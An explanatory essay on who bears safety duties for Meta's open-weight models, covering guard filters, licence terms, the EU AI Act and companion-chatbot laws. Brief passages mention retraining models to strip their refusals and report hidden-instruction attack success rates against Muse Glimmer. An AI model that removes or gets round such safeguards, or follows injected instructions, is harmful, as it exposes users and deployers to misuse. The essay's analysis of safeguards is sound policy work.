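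The harder problem is deciding which software should run the filter by default. A file of weights cannot start a second program, and an independent survey of Meta's Llama 4 release lists Llama Guard 4 separately from the chat models, so the only safeguard that currently comes with a chat model's download is its trained refusals. Whether a guard also runs by default depends on software such as Ollama and OGX and on the cloud companies. SentinelLABS describe a "governance inversion", in which responsibility spreads across thousands of homes and server rooms while nearly everyone depends on models from a few laboratories. Meta cannot inspect those homes, but it could package a small guard with each instruct model and ask distributors to start both together.

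## What licences and laws require of deployers

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires licensees to obey the law and follow an Acceptable Use Policy, but it does not require them to run a guard model. A company can therefore ignore Meta's advice to use Llama Guard without losing its right to use the model.

Meta's advice to filter appears in model cards and developer guides. The paper *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes use policies from documents like model cards, which may list out-of-scope uses but are not legally binding.

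### What Llama licensees agree to

The Llama licence makes the licensee "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing" the model. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in a database of companies' terms, links the clause to similar disclaimers from Ford and the video generator Kling AI. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers much ordinary free software, has a nearly identical sentence. The clause is therefore boilerplate and does not depend on Llama Guard.

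Licensees also agree to cover Meta's costs if someone sues over their use of Llama. These terms bind only Meta and the licensee. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, the licence does not stop his parents from suing either company, because they never signed it. The licence mainly affects which company pays.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits certain uses but doesn't prescribe safeguards. Licensees promise not to use Llama 4, "or allow others to use" it, for purposes such as terrorism or the exploitation of children. The phrase "allow others" gives deployers an indirect reason to filter. If a bank's chatbot writes scam letters for a customer, the bank may have allowed a prohibited use without wanting to. But "allow" is vague, because although a bank that knew about the letters and did nothing has clearly allowed them, one that never checked could argue that it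 had not.

The policy also forbids licensees to remove safety measures intentionally. Retraining Llama to strip out its refusals probably breaks that rule, but a licensee who never downloads Llama Guard has removed nothing. Licensees must also tell users about known dangers of their system. This would cover dangerous answers that a company saw while testing its unfiltered chatbot, but a company that ran no tests might have nothing to disclose.

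### Enforcement of the use policy

Developers disclose little about how they enforce their acceptable use policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a blog post from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, covers ten leading developers. All ten published their policies, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The figures come from a 2023 index, so some companies may have become more open since.

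Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks it, and the former licensee must then delete the model, but Meta has no way to check that they have. Transformer noted that Meta announced it would let the US military use its models a few days after calling the Chinese military's use of Llama unauthorised. Meta could give this permission by announcing it, but a prohibition works only if the user complies or a court can force them to.

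The licence has more force against an established company, which is publicly known and has customers and lawyers who review its contracts. Such a company would have to replace the model if Meta terminated the licence. Established companies are also the deployers most likely to have a filter already.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that releases a model is the model's provider. A software firm that builds a chatbot on Llama and sells it under its own name is the provider of an AI system. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses such a system in its work, such as a hospital that buys the firm's chatbot.

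The table lists the rules that matter most for filters, together with two American laws on companion chatbots.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, including information for companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models released earlier |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Testing, and measures to reduce large-scale risks | Same dates |
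| AI Act, Article 50 | Provider of a chatbot | Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | A protocol against self-harm content, and referrals to crisis services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | Operator of an AI companion | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, and referrals to crisis services | 5 November 2025 |

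None of these provisions of the AI Act mentions a guard model. Article 53 helps deployers choose one by entitling companies that build on a model to information about its capabilities and limits. The Act does not specifically require this information to include a violation rate, although deployers would want that number most.

The EU AI Act exempts open models from the documentation duties in Article 53 unless they pose systemic risk. Those duties are the part of the article that would be most useful to someone deciding whether to filter. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open if some commercial users need a separate agreement. Llama 4's licence fails that test because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

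The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train Llama 3.1 405B. However, Article 55 is about dangers on a very large scale, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks, rather than problems like a chatbot giving a teenager a cruel answer.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, but it still has to comply with the AI Act.

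A company that retrains a model can become a provider too, which might seem to cover anyone who strips out Llama's refusals. But the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Suppose someone retrains Llama 3.1 405B on 13,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. That takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, roughly 400,000 times as many.

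Computing power is a sensible proxy for new capabilities but a poor one for changes in safety. In the FalseReject experiments, adding 1,300 training examples made a small Llama model much safer. A similarly small set of bad examples could make a model much less safe, and the person who used it would not take on the duties of a model provider.

Meta does not license Llama 4 to companies based in the EU, so they cannot lawfully deploy it. The restriction applies to Meta's multimodal Llama models, and Llama 4 accepts images as well as text. People in the EU may still use products that others have built on the model.

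### Companion-chatbot laws

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, comes closer to requiring a filter. It applies to operators, meaning those who make a companion chatbot available to users in California. A companion chatbot gives humanlike responses and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. A bot used only for customer service does not count.

An operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. It must publish the protocol and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a helpline. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to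 engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law does not prescribe a method. A company that ran an unfiltered Llama model could argue that the model's trained refusals and a careful system prompt were its protocol, but this would be risky if the company had never tested them.

Llama Guard alone probably would not satisfy the law either. In Meta's test of Llama 3 405B, even full filtering let through more than a third of self-harm violations. The duty to refer people to a helpline is a bigger problem. A woman who writes that she can't see the point of going on is not encouraging self-harm, so Llama Guard 4 may correctly label her message "safe" even though the law requires a referral. The operator needs to detect distress with another classifier or a separate category in Llama Guard's policy.

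SB 243 also leaves gaps that resemble those in the hazard taxonomy. Its rule on sexual content would not cover a chatbot that sends a 13-year-old affectionate but non-explicit messages. Its break reminders might slightly reduce dependence, but the law does not stop the chatbot from asking the child to stay after a reminder appears.

SB 243 probably does not make Meta responsible for companion chatbots that others build with Llama, because a company that only publishes weights does not obviously make such a chatbot available to anyone. Meta would be the operator of any companion characters on its own apps, and would owe duties to the teenagers who use them.

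### Muse Glimmer and its licence

After a period of releasing only closed models, Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model for running AI agents on a home computer. Meta released it under Apache 2.0. This licence has no list of prohibited uses, and Meta cannot revoke it over a use it dislikes.

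Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, refers developers to a usage policy. A copy of the card in Interfaze's *Muse Glimmer 30B* shows that this policy is a separate file in Meta's repository. The Apache 2.0 licence does not incorporate the policy, so a deployer that broke it would probably not lose its licence. Apache 2.0 still makes deployers solely responsible for judging whether their use is appropriate.

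The card repeats almost word for word Meta's advice for Llama 4 to add guardrails around the model. Meta also tested Glimmer with safeguards that filtered prompts and answers, but the card does not name the safeguards or give results for the combination. The released files include the weights, two compressed versions, an image encoder and a small model that speeds up generation, but no guard model. Meta's developer site lists Glimmer among its models, and its safety menu still points to Llama Protections.

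Llama Guard 4 is hard to run alongside a model like Glimmer. The smaller compressed version of Glimmer needs about 20 gigabytes of memory with its image encoder and speed-up model, which leaves about 4 gigabytes on the 24-gigabyte graphics card it is meant for. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and would need about 24 gigabytes in its usual 16-bit form, or about 6 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Meta's compressed guard for phones would fit, but it handles only text.

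Glimmer is mainly meant to act on the user's behalf, so hidden instructions may be a more serious problem than rude answers. Meta reports that 28.4% of hidden-instruction attacks in the Siren AgentDojo test succeeded against Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6, two models of about the same size. Meta recommends further guardrails for agents, such as asking a person to confirm any action that cannot be undone.

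Glimmer is not meant for anyone under 18, and the card also makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to any minors who may use their systems. A student who installs a homework helper for her younger brother would therefore take on this duty, probably without having read the card or knowing that the duty exists.

### Meta's release framework

The business site Verdict reported that Meta had evaluated Glimmer under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and assessed it for open-weight release. Meta says the framework sets threat models, evaluation methods and deployment thresholds for its most advanced models. Meta claims less in the Glimmer card, where it says Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the larger model it learned from. Meta's staff assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence".

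Meta rated Glimmer's risk "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the chemical and biological weapons rating is based on tests of Glimmer itself. Meta inferred the other two from Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model that had received the same rating. This inference is reasonable for raw ability, since a weaker model should not be better at hacking, but it is less convincing for a model that anyone can retrain and run without supervision.

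The framework concerns catastrophic risks, so it does not determine whether a deployer needs a filter. A model can pass it easily and still write erotica for a child or give bad advice about pills.

### Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Glimmer, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow soon. They appeared 66 days later, on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, closed.

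The open version differs from the one Meta had been running since August. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta's engineers write that they gave it further safety training to resist misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", which prepares it for deployers who leave the filters out. Meta's emphasis was markedly different with Llama 4, which it described as not designed to be deployed in isolation.

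How well the training works is still unclear. Meta says the results show "strong safeguards" and that the model met the release thresholds of its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently the successor to the earlier framework. The announcement gives no violation rate or false refusal rate, but Meta promises a full evaluation report later. If the extra training made the model refuse more harmless requests, developers will soon complain, as they did about Llama 2. Retraining could remove the new refusals.

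Meta released the weights under a new Muse Model License, which lets many developers use the model for free. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model through an online service. Under the Commission's test, that condition would probably disqualify the model from the AI Act's exemption for open models.

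### Who should carry the duty

One argument for putting the duty on deployers is that they know their users and can act quickly. A tutoring company, for example, knows that its users are nine years old, can read its own logs and can change a filter the same afternoon. It also earns the money from the product. The companion-chatbot laws follow this reasoning by addressing operators. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports a political argument from Zuckerberg, who wants a balance of power that favours people to be the foundation for dealing with safety risks and objects to a few companies controlling advanced AI. If Meta had to answer for everything people did with its weights, it might stop publishing them, and the hospital and the fiction site would lose the freedom to set their own limits.

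One argument for putting more of the duty on Meta is that it can do some work once that deployers would otherwise repeat thousands of times. If 10,000 deployers each needed two days to choose, install and test a guard, the total would be 20,000 days of work, and many deployers would never start. If Meta spent 500 days packaging a guard with the model, most of that work would be unnecessary. Meta also benefits when more people use its models. It can measure the model's violation rate without a guard before release, which a small deployer may be unable to do.

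Legal scholars who study the economics of accidents often favour giving a duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Under that principle, Meta should supply a default filter and publish the error rates with and without it, because it can do so at the lowest cost. The deployer should handle the tasks Meta cannot do, such as writing a policy for a children's tutor or finding out how old the users are. Current rules give deployers most of their share of this work but give Meta very little of its share.

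Deployers may trust a default filter too much. If Llama Guard is already running, a company may assume that it covers grooming or dependence, which the standard categories handle badly or not at all. Meta would have to explain these gaps as prominently as it advertised the protection.

Running Muse Spark Open at home takes two high-end Macs with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, so most people will probably use it through a hosting company. The larger hosts need a commercial agreement with Meta. Meta could use that agreement to make them filter answers by default, while letting customers opt out. Neither Meta's announcement nor the Financial Express article mentions such a condition.
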